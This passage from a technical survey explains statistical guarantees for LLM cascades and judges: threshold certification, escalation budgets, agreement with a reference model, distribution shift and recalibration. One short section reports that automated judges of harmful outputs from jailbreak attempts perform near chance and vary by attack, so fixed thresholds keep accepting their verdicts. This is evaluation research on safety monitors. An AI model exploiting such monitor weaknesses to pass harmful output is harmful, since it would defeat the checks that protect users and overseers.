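Sun and colleagues tested the method on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag), using 300 test queries from each. The table shows their main results, with costs relative to a simple routing rule.

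| | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCRC: accepted errors per query | 16.7% | 23.7% | 35.0% |
| CompCRC: accuracy | 83.3% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
| Middle model alone: accuracy | 85.0% | 86.7% | 69.3% |
| CompCRC: cost | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Middle model alone: cost | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Lowest target that passed | 35% | 30% | 40% |

These results used a target of 45%, which permits accepted errors on almost half of all queries. On MMLU, even the smallest model was wrong on only 25% of the test questions, so accepting all its answers would have met the target. The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three datasets. CompCRC had fewer accepted errors than a version that certifies the cascade as a whole, but only by four to six queries out of 300.

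The guarantee applies to a target chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a user who tries several targets and keeps the lowest that passes, so the lowest passing targets are less impressive than they seem.

The MMLU certification cases also seem to have differed from the test cases. Accepted errors came to about 40% of queries in certification but 16.7% in the test. Chance can't explain such a large gap, and on the other two datasets the figures differed by no more than about two points. The test cases were easier here, but the guarantee could have failed if they had been harder.

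Dividing the target among the models shows which one needs attention, but it can reject a cascade that meets the target overall. On HellaSwag with a 35% target, the three models' certification figures added up to 31.9%, but the cascade failed because the second model's figure was 11.0%, above its 8.8% share.

### Errors that count as zero

When all three models decline a query, CompCRC still returns the answer with the highest confidence among those already generated. Errors in these answers do not count as accepted errors, and neither do errors made by the backup policy that takes over when certification fails.

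This hardly affected the reported results, because the cascade accepted an answer to all but three of the 900 test queries. Those three were all in GSM8K, and the reported figures imply that the fallback got all three wrong. The system delivered 74 wrong answers on that dataset, and the cascade had accepted only 71 of them.

In the opening example, both models decline 160 of the 1,000 queries. If the cascade answers those anyway and gets 40% of them wrong, that adds 64 wrong answers to the 62 it accepted. Customers then get wrong answers to 12.6% of their queries, while accepted errors stay at 6.2% of queries. Raising the thresholds further would widen this gap, because accepted errors would fall close to zero but customers would still receive answers from the same two models.

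*Conformal Cascade* has the same gap, because it returns the last model's most frequent answer when no set narrows to one option. Sun and colleagues ran a three-model version on their MMLU test questions, and it used this fallback for 13.7% of them. Its accuracy was 85.0%, slightly higher than CompCRC's 83.3%, but it cost about 18 times as much, largely because it samples 16 answers from each model it queries.

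Sun and colleagues do not give a guarantee for all delivered answers, which they leave to future work. The support company can avoid the problem by sending declined queries to its staff. If it has to answer every query automatically, it can count fallback answers as accepted during calibration. Coverage is then 100%, so the target applies to the error rate across all queries.

### Comparing the guarantees

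The methods differ in what they limit as well as in how they set the thresholds.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Labelled data | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEC with two models | Accepted error rate, at most α | One set for choosing both thresholds | On average, but the proof fails |
| Jia and colleagues | Accepted error rate, at most α | One set, with part reserved for choosing where to start | High-probability |
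| *Conformal Cascade* | Accepted errors per query, at most Kα | One set for calibrating every model | On average |
| CompCRC | Accepted errors per query, at most α | Separate sets for building, choosing and certifying | On average, with failed certification counted as zero errors |

Of these four methods, only Jia and colleagues' provides a valid limit on the error rate among accepted answers, which a company needs if it plans to use those answers without checking them.

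## Can escalation costs be bounded when the largest model is the reference?

Many large data jobs have no human labels. A company that wants to filter or label millions of records may accept the largest model's answers but be unable to afford running that model on every record. The company can treat those answers as correct and call the model to get calibration labels one at a time. Calibration and escalation then draw on the same budget, so the aim is to obtain the guarantee with as few calls as possible.

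Suppose the support company wants to search a million closed conversations for those about a disputed charge. The large model costs one cent per conversation, or $10,000 for the whole archive. The small model costs almost nothing and scores each conversation by the probability it assigns to the conversation being about a disputed charge. Database researchers call the large model the *oracle* and the small one the *proxy*. An error is a disagreement with the large model, so escalated cases count as correct.

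### Accuracy, precision and recall

Here, *accuracy* is the share of all records whose final answer matches the large model's. Escalated records always match, so an accuracy target of 95% is the same as a 5% limit on accepted errors per query. *Precision* is the share of returned records that qualify for the results, and *recall* is the share of qualifying records that the system returns.

An accuracy target is of little use for rare cases. If 20,000 of the million conversations are about a disputed charge, a system that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but finds none of them. A system that returns 22,500 conversations, 18,000 of them correctly, has 80% precision and 90% recall.

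### Where to spend the labels

Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, developed a method called SUPG for searches of this kind. They worked with biologists who wanted to find the frames that showed hummingbirds, fewer than one in a thousand, in nine months of video of flowers. The user sets a target for either precision or recall, a failure probability and a fixed number of labels. When Kang and colleagues tried the obvious method with a 90% precision target, precision fell below 65% in more than half of 100 runs.

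A uniform random sample wastes most of its labels on frames with no bird. SUPG instead samples records in proportion to the square root of their score, so a frame with a score of 0.81 is about three times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.09. It then weights each sampled record to correct for its chance of selection. Kang and colleagues prove that the square root minimises the variance of the estimate if the scores are calibrated. They also spread a tenth of the sampling probability evenly over all records, in case the scores are bad.

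SUPG's guarantee relies on a bell-curve approximation, so it holds only as the number of labels grows. The method also handles a precision target or a recall target but not both, because meeting both could take an unlimited number of labels.

*Semantic Operators* (2024), which introduced the data-processing system LOTUS, meets both targets by not limiting the number of calls to the large model. Its filter accepts records that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the large model. The upper threshold protects precision and the lower one protects recall, each with half of δ. If the scores are poor, the large model may have to decide almost the whole archive. In a fact-checking test with 90% targets and a δ of 20%, the optimised program ran 1.7 times as fast as the full one and kept 99.8% of its accuracy. LOTUS uses SUPG's approximation, so its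 guarantee has the same weakness.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, replaced the approximation with a test that is valid for small samples. Their method, BARGAIN, also decides during calibration where the next label should go. For precision and accuracy targets, it works as follows:

1. Choose about 20 candidate thresholds, evenly spaced through the ranking, and start with the highest.
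2. Draw a random record from those above the threshold and have the large model label it.
3. Test the threshold after each new label. If it passes, move to the next one down, reusing the labels where possible.
4. Stop when the labels run out or the current threshold looks unlikely to pass, and use the last threshold that passed.

This is fixed-sequence testing with a sample that grows as needed. It largely avoids the starting-point trap, because it collects more labels when a strict threshold has too few, instead of failing that threshold. It also collects no labels for records far below the final threshold.

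An ordinary test loses its guarantee if it is repeated as cases accumulate. Suppose a company sets α and δ to 10% and runs the exact binomial test after 22, 38 and 52 cases, stopping at the first pass. The test allows zero, one and two errors at those points. A threshold with a true error rate of 10% would then pass about 17% of the time instead of 10%, and further checks would raise that figure.

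BARGAIN uses the betting test described earlier, which stays valid even if the company checks after every label. With a stake of one half, 48 correct answers in a row are enough to certify a 10% target, and the company can stop there. The rule for giving up on a threshold can be rough, since giving up never certifies anything.

For accuracy targets, BARGAIN's main algorithm is stricter than necessary because it tests agreement only among the accepted records, although the target covers all records. If the pipeline accepts half the records, a 95% overall accuracy target permits a 10% error rate among them, but the algorithm allows only 5%. Zeighami and colleagues describe an extension that takes the escalated records into account.

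### How much BARGAIN saves

Zeighami and colleagues compared BARGAIN with two baselines: SUPG, which they adapted to accuracy targets, and a simple method using uniform sampling and Hoeffding's bound. They gave both baselines the best of ten label budgets. The table shows the share of calls to the large model that each method avoided, counting calibration labels as calls. The target was 90% accuracy with δ at 10%, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The BARGAIN column uses the version that sets a separate threshold for each answer.

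| Dataset | Records that match | SUPG | Hoeffding | BARGAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 23% | 3.2% | 0% | 36.7% |
| Court opinions | 59% | 24.4% | 0% | 58.6% |
| Film scripts | 22% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 25% | 4.4% | 0% | 42.9% |
| OntoNotes (text) | 2% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 98.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| TACRED (text) | 2% | 80.1% | 79.9% | 99.2% |
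| Street video | 29% | 7.5% | 0% | 75.7% |

On the first four datasets, which used GPT-4o-mini as the small model and GPT-4o as the reference, BARGAIN avoided 37% of calls on average and SUPG avoided 8%. The figures near 100% on three datasets are less impressive, because answering "no" to everything would already meet a 90% target there.

According to the paper's abstract, BARGAIN reduces cost by up to 86% more than SUPG. That figure seems to describe the growth in calls avoided, from an average of 35% of records with SUPG to 65% with BARGAIN. The number of calls made fell by a little under half.

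With a 90% precision target and 400 labels, BARGAIN also found more of the matching records on every dataset. For game reviews, its recall was 89%, compared with 59% for SUPG.

### Recall when matches are rare

The exact test needs at least 22 sampled matches, all above the threshold, to certify 90% recall with a δ of 10%. On ImageNet, where one photograph in a thousand matches, a uniform sample would need about 22,000 labeled photographs to contain that many. Oversampling photographs with high scores finds matches faster but gives little information about matches with low scores.

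Zeighami and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for a broad class of methods. If a method samples higher scores at least as often as lower ones and guarantees recall on every possible dataset, its precision must be low when matches are few. With 400 labels, the strict version of BARGAIN had a precision of 0.1% on ImageNet, the same as returning every photograph.

Their alternative ignores matches in score ranges where fewer than 2% of records match. This raised precision on ImageNet to 97.8% and still met the recall target, but the guarantee no longer covers matches with low scores. SUPG's guarantee has no such exception, but SUPG can miss the same records. When Zeighami and colleagues relabelled blocks of about 100 ImageNet photographs as matches, including the lowest-scoring ones, SUPG missed its target, sometimes in three-quarters of runs or more, although δ was 10%.

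### Limits on escalation and spending

A company with a fixed archive can run the small model on every record and count the scores below each threshold, so it doesn't need statistics to predict how many records it will escalate. The cascade in *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs a small model on extracts, then on the full document, and sends what remains to GPT-5.5. The paper tests pairs of thresholds for agreement with GPT-5.5 and uses these counts to pick the cheapest pair that passes.

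On average, 14.6% of records reached GPT-5.5. But in one of the 13 test settings, the cascade missed its 90% target in 6 of 20 runs, with δ at 5%. A valid procedure would miss six or more times in a given setting less than once in a thousand times. He and colleagues say they have not resolved the discrepancy, so the experiment does not yet confirm the guarantee.

Future live queries may, by chance, be harder than those in the sample. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applies learn-then-test to the escalation rate. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the share of queries escalated exceeds the budget. The number escalated in a sample is binomial, so the usual binomial test applies. The method tests the thresholds in order, from the one that escalates least to the one that escalates most.

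This test needs only scores, not labels. If the support company wants to escalate at most half its queries, with δ at 10%, it can certify any threshold fixed in advance that escalates 970 or fewer of 2,000 unlabelled queries. The company can always meet a limit on escalations by escalating nothing, whereas an error target may be impossible to meet.

Pona and colleagues tested both kinds of limit on 500 random splits of data from a system that screens messages for risk. With a 30% budget and δ at 10%, the basic test exceeded the budget in 8.6% of splits with a strong second model and 6.6% with a weak one. They then set a target of 80% accuracy, measured against the datasets' labels, so the second model's mistakes counted too.

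| Strong second model, 80% accuracy target | Learn-then-test | Obvious method |
|---|---|---|
| Splits that returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Splits that missed the target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average share escalated, when a threshold was returned | 45.2% | 20.8% |

The safety margin more than doubled the escalation rate, and in a third of the splits no threshold passed.

A budget can also apply to each query. *C3PO* (Valkanas, Pal and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance that a query costs more than a set amount. It runs the cascade on calibration queries, sorts the costs and checks one of the highest. With 99 queries and a 10% limit, the 90th-lowest cost must be within the set amount, so at most nine queries may exceed it. This is the conformal risk control rule with "over budget" in place of "accepted and wrong", and its guarantee also holds on average. Among the thresholds that pass,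 C3PO picks those that make the cascade's answers match the largest model's most often on separate queries, so it needs no human labels.

With two models, raising the threshold can only make more queries exceed the limit, so the proof of conformal risk control covers the choice of threshold. With three or more, the search compares combinations of thresholds that can't be ranked on a single scale. The check doesn't correct for choosing among them, so a strict guarantee would need a further step, such as testing the chosen combination on fresh queries.

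To limit its total bill, the company needs a maximum cost per call as well as a limit on how often queries are expensive. Even if 90% of queries cost at most 5 cents, the average could be as high as 14.5 cents if the other 10% cost a dollar each. The company could cap the cost per call by, for example, limiting the length of the model's output.

### When a budget and an error target conflict

Consider again the small model that is wrong on 240 of 1,000 queries, and suppose the large model is always right. A target of 95% accuracy across all queries permits 50 accepted errors, so the company must escalate at least 190 queries, even if the confidence score identifies every error. In general,

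share escalated ≥ base error rate − permitted errors per query

A budget of 15% is therefore impossible with this model, whatever the score or the number of labels.

A realistic score makes the conflict worse. The score in the earlier example left 40 errors in the more confident half of the queries and 200 in the other half. With that score, the company can accept the first half and only about 25 more queries before it reaches 50 errors. It must escalate the remaining 475, so it can't meet a budget of 30%, although it could with a better score.

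The company can certify both limits by testing each at δ/2 and keeping only thresholds that pass both tests. If no threshold passes both, it has to relax a limit or improve a model. Adding models to the chain may not help. Across five benchmarks and eight models, *Is Escalation Worth It?* found that long fixed chains did worse than the best two-model cascades.

The company also can't enforce the budget by accepting every answer once the money runs out, because the extra answers have low confidence and the error guarantee doesn't cover them. It can instead leave those cases undecided, which keeps the guarantee but means fewer customers get an answer.

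### Agreement with a model that makes mistakes

All the guarantees based on a reference model concern agreement with it, not truth. Suppose the large model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the cascade agrees with it on 95. If the five disagreements all fall on questions the large model got right, the cascade is right on 85. If they all fall on questions it got wrong, the cascade is right on 95. With agreement a and reference accuracy r, the cascade's accuracy is between

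r − (1 − a) and r + (1 − a)

with an upper limit of 100%. If the disagreements are unrelated to the large model's mistakes, accuracy is about 86%, close to the bottom of the range.

These figures hold only if the cascade answers every question. If the 95% agreement applies only to an accepted half of the questions, all ten of the large model's mistakes could be in that half. The large model would then be right on only 80% of the accepted questions, and the cascade on as few as 75%.

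A small difference between agreement and accuracy doesn't show that the reference is reliable. He and colleagues report average agreement of 94.1% with GPT-5.5 and average accuracy of 93.8% against benchmark labels. But the reference could be wrong 10% of the time even if a cascade has 95% agreement and 95% accuracy, as in the example above. He and colleagues say that guaranteeing correctness requires an upper bound on the reference's error rate.

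The company can get that bound by having its staff check a random sample. If they find 40 errors in 500 of the large model's answers, the exact upper bound on its error rate at δ = 5% is 10.3%. Combined with 95% agreement, also certified at δ = 5%, this guarantees an accuracy of only 84.7%. Checking the cascade's final answers instead usually gives a better guarantee. If 50 of 500 are wrong, the upper bound at δ = 10% is 11.9%, which guarantees 88.1% accuracy with the same number of human labels.

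## How do the guarantees fail when users, prompts or models change?

The guarantees described so far hold only if the cases seen in use resemble those in the calibration set. But customers, products, prompts and models all change, so the same threshold can meet its target in March and miss it in June. Statisticians call this difference between calibration and use *distribution shift*.

### When the mix of cases changes

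Suppose that 90% of the outputs the support company accepts concern easy questions and 10% concern hard ones. The error rate is 2% for the easy ones and 30% for the hard ones, so the accepted error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

which meets a 5% target. If easy and hard questions each make up half of the accepted outputs, the rate is 16%, although the model is no worse at either kind. The hard share only has to rise from 10% to 11% for the company to miss its target.

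These are shares of accepted outputs, and the mix of incoming queries has to change more to have the same effect. Suppose the pipeline accepts 60% of easy queries and 20% of hard ones. If a quarter of all queries are hard, they make up 10% of accepted outputs, as in the example. If half of all queries are hard, they make up 25% of accepted outputs, the error rate rises to 9%, and coverage falls from 50% to 40%. A confidence score that is lower for hard queries offsets part of the shift because more of them are escalated, but here the error rate still almost doubles.

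As in the earlier example of card and debt questions, the average also hides a failing group before anything changes, since 30% of accepted answers to hard questions are already wrong. If every group met the target separately, a change in the mix of groups could not break the guarantee as long as each group's error rate stayed the same.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses *slack* to mean how much accuracy the accepted outputs can lose before they miss the target. In the example, the slack is 0.2 percentage points. Collecting more labels doesn't increase the slack and often reduces it. At the 10% target used earlier, the exact test allows an observed error rate of at most 5% with 100 accepted cases, and at most 9.1% with 2,000. A larger calibration set therefore lets the company choose a lower threshold, which leaves less slack for later changes.

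### Four kinds of change

When the users change, the inputs change, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. This is called *covariate shift*. It happens, for example, when a bank opens in a new country and starts to receive messages in another language.

*Label shift* is a change in how often each label is the correct one. Suppose a judge gives a confident "send" verdict to 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. If one draft in ten is bad, 1.2% of these verdicts are wrong. If the model that writes the drafts gets worse and half of them are bad, 10% of these verdicts are wrong, even though the judge still approves good and bad drafts at the same rates.

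What counts as a correct reply can also change, which is called *concept shift*. If the company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, replies that quote the old period become wrong, but the queries and the model's confidence scores stay the same.

Finally, the company may change the pipeline itself by rewording a prompt, adding an option or replacing a model. This changes the confidence scores and verdicts, even though the queries and right answers stay the same.

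Only some of these changes can be detected without new labels. A new language shows up in the inputs, but a new refund policy changes neither the inputs nor the confidence scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no method can guarantee calibrated confidence on new cases using only old labels and unlabelled new cases, unless it makes some assumption about how the old and new cases are related.

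They also give an example in which overall accuracy does not show the change. A judge reports a confidence of 0.25 on half of the cases and 0.75 on the other half. In the original data, it is right on 25% and 75% of those cases respectively. In the new data, the two accuracies are swapped. Overall accuracy is 50% in both datasets, and the distribution of confidence scores is the same. But among the outputs accepted at a threshold of 0.5, 25% are wrong in the original data and 75% are wrong in the new data.

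### Tests of thresholds on new data

Several studies have set a threshold on one kind of data and tested it on another, with very different results.

| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | The chatbots whose answers the cascade judged | Target met in 91% to 100% of runs |
| Kotte, new dataset | The source of the text or questions | Target missed in 14 of 16 moves |
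| Kotte, same dataset in order | The date or source document | Target missed in 15 of 25 configurations |
| Saeed and colleagues, learned score | The task, class frequencies or options | Target missed in 3 to 5 of 27 tests |
| Saeed and colleagues, highest probability | The task, class frequencies or options | Target missed in 5 to 15 of 27 tests |
| *Confidence Is Not a Promise* | The language, from English to 51 other locales | Target met in 8 of 51 locales |

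The rates aren't directly comparable, because Jung and colleagues count random splits of one dataset while the others count different settings. But the size and type of the change explain much of the difference between them.

Jung and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena data so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and the test pairs. The judges, their prompts and the source of the questions stayed the same. In 1,000 runs at each of five targets, from 70% to 90% agreement, the cascade met each target in at least 90.7% of runs. Coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the test without a shift.

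This was a mild change. The chatbots on both sides came from the same pool, so there was no reason to expect harder test pairs. A company that calibrates on today's chatbots and judges next year's may find that the new answers are closer in quality, which would make the choice harder for both models and people. Average agreement was 90.1% for a 90% target. As in the main tests, this is closer to the target than the published procedure should allow, which is a reason for some caution about the success rates.

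Kotte tested far more severe shifts between datasets, including calibrating on news articles and then finding names in informal online text, and calibrating on trivia questions and then answering questions people had typed into Google. The target error rate was 10%, but the base error rate on the new data was between 40% and 84%. To meet the target, any method would have had to refuse at least a third of the outputs in the easiest case and 82% in the hardest, so a threshold chosen on easier data was almost bound to fail. The thresholds that met the target accepted almost no outputs.

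Many of the thresholds were probably doubtful before the move. Kotte reports almost no certificates for these tasks at a 10% target even without a shift, so most of the 14 thresholds that failed can't have had a valid certificate. The failures show that a threshold doesn't carry over to a much harder dataset, but they give little evidence of how often a properly certified one would hold after a smaller change.

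Kotte ran two milder tests. The first split the data in order within each dataset, by publication date for the news articles and by source document for the trivia questions, and 60% of configurations missed the target. The second drew high-error outputs up to three times as often, and the share of misses rose from 8% to 56%. Misses rose because this sampling raises the error rate among accepted outputs. If 9% of accepted outputs are wrong and the wrong ones become three times as common relative to the right ones, the error rate rises to 27/118, or 23%.

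*Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested JEV, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option, on requests to a digital assistant. A threshold calibrated in English for 95% accuracy kept that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). Ordinary typing errors also broke a guarantee calibrated on clean text.

When the calibration and test cases were exchangeable, learn-then-test met its guarantee in all 190 of the paper's evaluations, while the obvious method violated it in 147. But on two sets of about 3,000 new items, learn-then-test violated its guarantee two out of six times. A valid test accounts for chance variation in the calibration sample, but not for a change in the distribution of cases.

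### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed et al., October 2026) covers the widest range of changes. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose among listed options in four tasks: news topics, film-review sentiment, yes-or-no reading questions and school science questions. They used two more datasets to represent unfamiliar data during calibration.

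They then tested the thresholds in nine new settings. Three were unfamiliar tasks, two had different class frequencies, one mixed in requests that matched none of the listed categories, and three had altered options. Testing three fine-tuned versions of each model in every setting gave 27 tests per model size. The table shows the results for a 10% target. Coverage and error are averages over the nine settings, with error counted as zero where the system accepted nothing.

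| Rule for accepting an answer | 0.6 billion: tests missed / coverage / error | 4 billion: tests missed / coverage / error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 15 / 43.4% / 16.0% | 5 / 55.5% / 7.7% |
| Learned score | 5 / 37.9% / 6.4% | 3 / 55.8% / 4.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 / 33.3% / 5.2% | 6 / 60.1% / 6.2% |
| Prediction set with one option left | 14 / 53.6% / 24.5% | 9 / 73.8% / 12.1% |

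The first two rules used the same calibration data and the same test, so the difference between them comes from the score. The learned score is a simple statistical model that predicts errors from the highest probability, the gap between the top two options, the overall uncertainty and the number of options. It was hardly better than the highest probability at ranking answers within each setting. Its advantage was probably that its values were more comparable across tasks, whereas a highest probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with 77.

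A change is most dangerous when a model's accuracy falls but its confidence doesn't, so the thresholds didn't always fail where the model was least accurate. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages in 77 categories, the smaller model was right only 19% of the time. In one fine-tuned version that Saeed and colleagues examined in detail, the learned score put the risk of error so high on these messages that the pipeline accepted none of them, so it made no errors on them. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the models stayed confident when they were wrong. The larger model accepted about two-thirds of the questions with an error rate of 16%, and the smaller one accepted 18% with an error rate of 27%.

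Some of the success in the table therefore comes from refusing to answer, so a count of missed targets should always appear beside coverage. The 27 tests also aren't independent, because each fine-tuned version was tested in all nine settings. Five of the full system's six misses with the larger model came from one version.

The full system also checks the format and consistency of the answers, and tries to match each input to a known task so that it can use a suitable threshold. These additions hardly changed the number of misses. Calibrating one threshold on the original tasks and another on the stand-in data, then applying the stricter of the two to every input, cut the misses to three and two. But Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after looking at the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

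Changing the class frequencies did little harm, because the news-topic task used to test this was easier than the average calibration task. Monitors based on confidence scores or input text caught at most 1% of these changes, while a test on how often the model chose each option caught 95% to 99%.

Saeed and colleagues also altered the options without changing the task. The table shows the error rate among accepted answers for one fine-tuned version of each model, with the learned score and a 10% target.

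| Change to the options | 0.6 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Different order | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Reworded labels | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| An extra wrong option similar to the right one | 6.5% | 3.7% |

The guarantee mostly held under these changes, and chance could explain the one figure above the target. The extra wrong option lowered the smaller model's accuracy the most, but it also lowered confidence, so the pipeline accepted fewer answers and fewer of those were wrong.

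Removing the correct option was far worse, because every remaining answer was then wrong. With the learned score, the smaller model still accepted 64% of these cases and the larger one 83%. The support company would have this problem if it launched a product without adding a category for it. The model would sort questions about the new product into old categories, often with high confidence.

### The same number on a different scale

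A threshold is set for the scores of one model with one prompt and one confidence formula. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 95% and 5% to two options. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes three formulas in use for turning these into a confidence score. The highest probability gives 0.95. JEV's formula, which scores an even guess as zero, gives 0.90. One of the scores returned by Laya, an open model of the same type, is based on entropy and gives 0.71. A company that switched between these formulas but kept a threshold of 0.92 would accept this answer under the first formula and escalate it under the other two.

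Adding options can also change the confidence scale. A JEV confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a highest probability of 95% with two options but 91% with ten.

A model update can have the same effect without changing any verdicts. In the earlier example, the support company certified a threshold of 0.85, which accepted 260 of 500 verdicts with 18 wrong. If the vendor releases a new version that outputs 0.85 where the old one output 0.75, the same threshold accepts 380 verdicts with 46 wrong, and the error rate rises from 6.9% to 12.1%. Coverage also rises, from 52% to 76%, which could easily look like an improvement.

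Recalibrating the confidence scores also changes their scale. Afrin and Shihab studied recalibration using thirteen model judges that output the probability that an answer was correct. The answers came from eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. They fitted a correction formula on one kind of task, applied it to another, and counted it as harmful if the corrected probabilities had a higher average squared error than the raw ones.

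In the 448 main transfers, Platt scaling, a correction with two adjustable numbers, did harm 34% of the time when fitted on the old task and 12% of the time when fitted on the new task. Temperature scaling, a simpler formula, did harm 13% of the time when fitted on the old task and 9% of the time when fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task. Changing the formula alone therefore gave most of the improvement from 34% to 9%, although each transfer had only 24 test cases, so small differences between these rates mean little.

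Both corrections normally keep the order of the scores, so a company that recalculated its threshold to match would accept the same outputs. Problems arise when the scores change but the threshold doesn't. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on other tasks and kept a threshold of 0.5, coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and refusals rose by more than 40%.

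Rewording a prompt can affect the scores even when its meaning stays the same. In the same study, the share of replies with no readable confidence number varied from 2% to 11% across such rewordings. The researchers gave these replies a score of 0.5, and a pipeline with that rule would escalate more or fewer cases depending on the wording. The company should therefore recalibrate the threshold whenever the model version, the full prompt, the list of options or the confidence formula changes.

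### Choosing a prompt on the calibration set

A company can also lose the guarantee before deployment, by using the calibration labels to choose its prompt. Suppose it tries 20 prompts, none of which meets the target, and tests each on separate labelled cases with δ at 10%. If each bad prompt has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If all the prompts share one calibration set, their results tend to rise and fall together, so the chance is usually lower. It can still be far above 10%, and the company would deploy the prompt whose good result was due to luck.

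The remedies are the same as for a search over thresholds. One is the Bonferroni correction, which for 20 prompts raises the minimum number of error-free accepted cases from 22 to 51. Each prompt also has its own scale, so the company has to search for a threshold within each prompt's share of δ. The company can instead choose the prompt using one set of labels and calibrate the threshold using another, which keeps the minimum at 22.

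*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo et al., 2023) gave an early, general method for choosing prompts with a statistical guarantee. It uses labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on each candidate prompt's loss, corrects for the number of candidates, and returns the prompts whose bounds are within the target. The user can then pick any of the returned prompts, such as the cheapest, because all the bounds hold simultaneously with the chosen probability.

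The method can also limit the average loss among the worst-affected cases, or how unevenly losses are spread. For graded losses, such as how toxic a reply is, this can expose harm that is not visible in the overall average. It adds little when outputs are either right or wrong, because if 4.8% of outputs are wrong, the worst tenth of cases has an error rate of 48% whether the errors fall on one group of customers or on everyone equally.

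Corrections of this kind require a list of prompts written in advance. In practice, someone often reads the errors on the calibration set, rewrites the prompt to fix them and tests again. Each new prompt then depends on the labels, and dividing δ by the number of attempts doesn't make the test valid. Copying calibration cases into the prompt as examples causes a similar problem, because the prompt then contains the answers. The company can edit its prompt as often as it likes on development data, as long as it calibrates the final version on labels that weren't used to write it.

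### When no threshold will work

After some changes, a new threshold can restore the guarantee, but with lower coverage. This fails if confidence no longer separates right verdicts from wrong ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports such a case for judges that decide whether a model's output is harmful. The study compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on four models' responses to jailbreak attempts.

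The judges' accuracy was often close to chance, and it varied with the model they judged, the attack method and the topic. Changing the threshold didn't help. For one judge on one model's outputs, the AUROC, which measures ranking quality (0.5 is chance), ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. With a ranking that poor, calibration on fresh labels would probably find no threshold that met a strict target, but a pipeline using a threshold set on ordinary outputs would keep accepting verdicts.

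The figures exaggerate how badly these judges would do on all outputs, because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But a judge in a real pipeline may well sit behind a similar filter. A company that validates a judge on all drafts and then uses it only on drafts that an earlier check has flagged has itself changed the mix of cases.

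### Cascades that keep learning

Some pipelines change as they answer queries. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade called Inter-Cascade. Each time the strong model answers an escalated query, it also writes a short strategy for solving similar problems. The system stores the strategy and adds it to the weak model's prompt when a similar query arrives. The paper reports up to 48% fewer calls to the strong model than with a standard cascade.

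The thresholds are set once, before the system begins to collect strategies, and then kept. Because the strategies are added to the weak model's prompt, the prompt it uses a week later differs from the one used at calibration. Its answers may well improve, but its confidence can rise faster than its accuracy. Suppose that at calibration the weak model accepts 200 queries and gets 10 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Later, with strategies in its prompt, it accepts 300 similar queries and gets 36 wrong. It now answers 264 queries correctly instead of 190, but its error rate on accepted queries has risen to 12%.

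Wu and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the error rate falls as strategies accumulate, but their theorem assumes that, at the same threshold, the weak model accepts at least as many queries as before and gets fewer of them wrong. A company would need to check this assumption. If a strategy is mistaken, the weak model might also repeat the strong model's error on every similar query.

The calibration procedure printed in the paper also tests thresholds from high to low and returns the first one that passes, even if earlier ones failed. This is a separate problem, because the proof for fixed-sequence testing depends on stopping at the first failure. If testing continues, there are many chances for a bad threshold to pass, so δ no longer limits the chance of a miss, even before the first strategy arrives.

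Learning also changes which queries reach the strong model. As the weak model learns to handle more queries, those it still escalates are likely to be harder on average than the ones used to set the strong model's threshold. The error rate among the strong model's accepted answers can then rise even though the model has not changed. If the company instead freezes the stored strategies after a period of learning and then calibrates both models on new labelled queries, the cascade is again a fixed procedure and the usual guarantees apply until the next update.

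## Can a threshold be kept valid after deployment?

A company can keep its guarantee through some changes if it knows what has changed or keeps collecting labels. Reweighting requires knowing the new mix of queries, separate thresholds require known groups, and methods that handle unknown changes require a steady supply of labels.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old labels are still right but come in the wrong proportions. The company can correct for this by giving each calibration case a weight:

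w(x) = how often input x occurs now / how often it occurred in the calibration data

Dividing the total weight of the accepted errors by the total weight of all accepted cases then gives an estimate of the error rate among accepted cases in the new mix.

Suppose that 400 of the company's 500 calibration queries were easy and 100 were hard. At a threshold of 0.90, the pipeline accepted 180 easy ones with 4 wrong and 20 hard ones with 6 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Now half of all queries are hard. Each easy case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard case a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the estimate becomes

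(4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5) / (180 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5) = 17.5 / 162.5 = 10.8%

which is above the 10% target, so the company needs a higher threshold.

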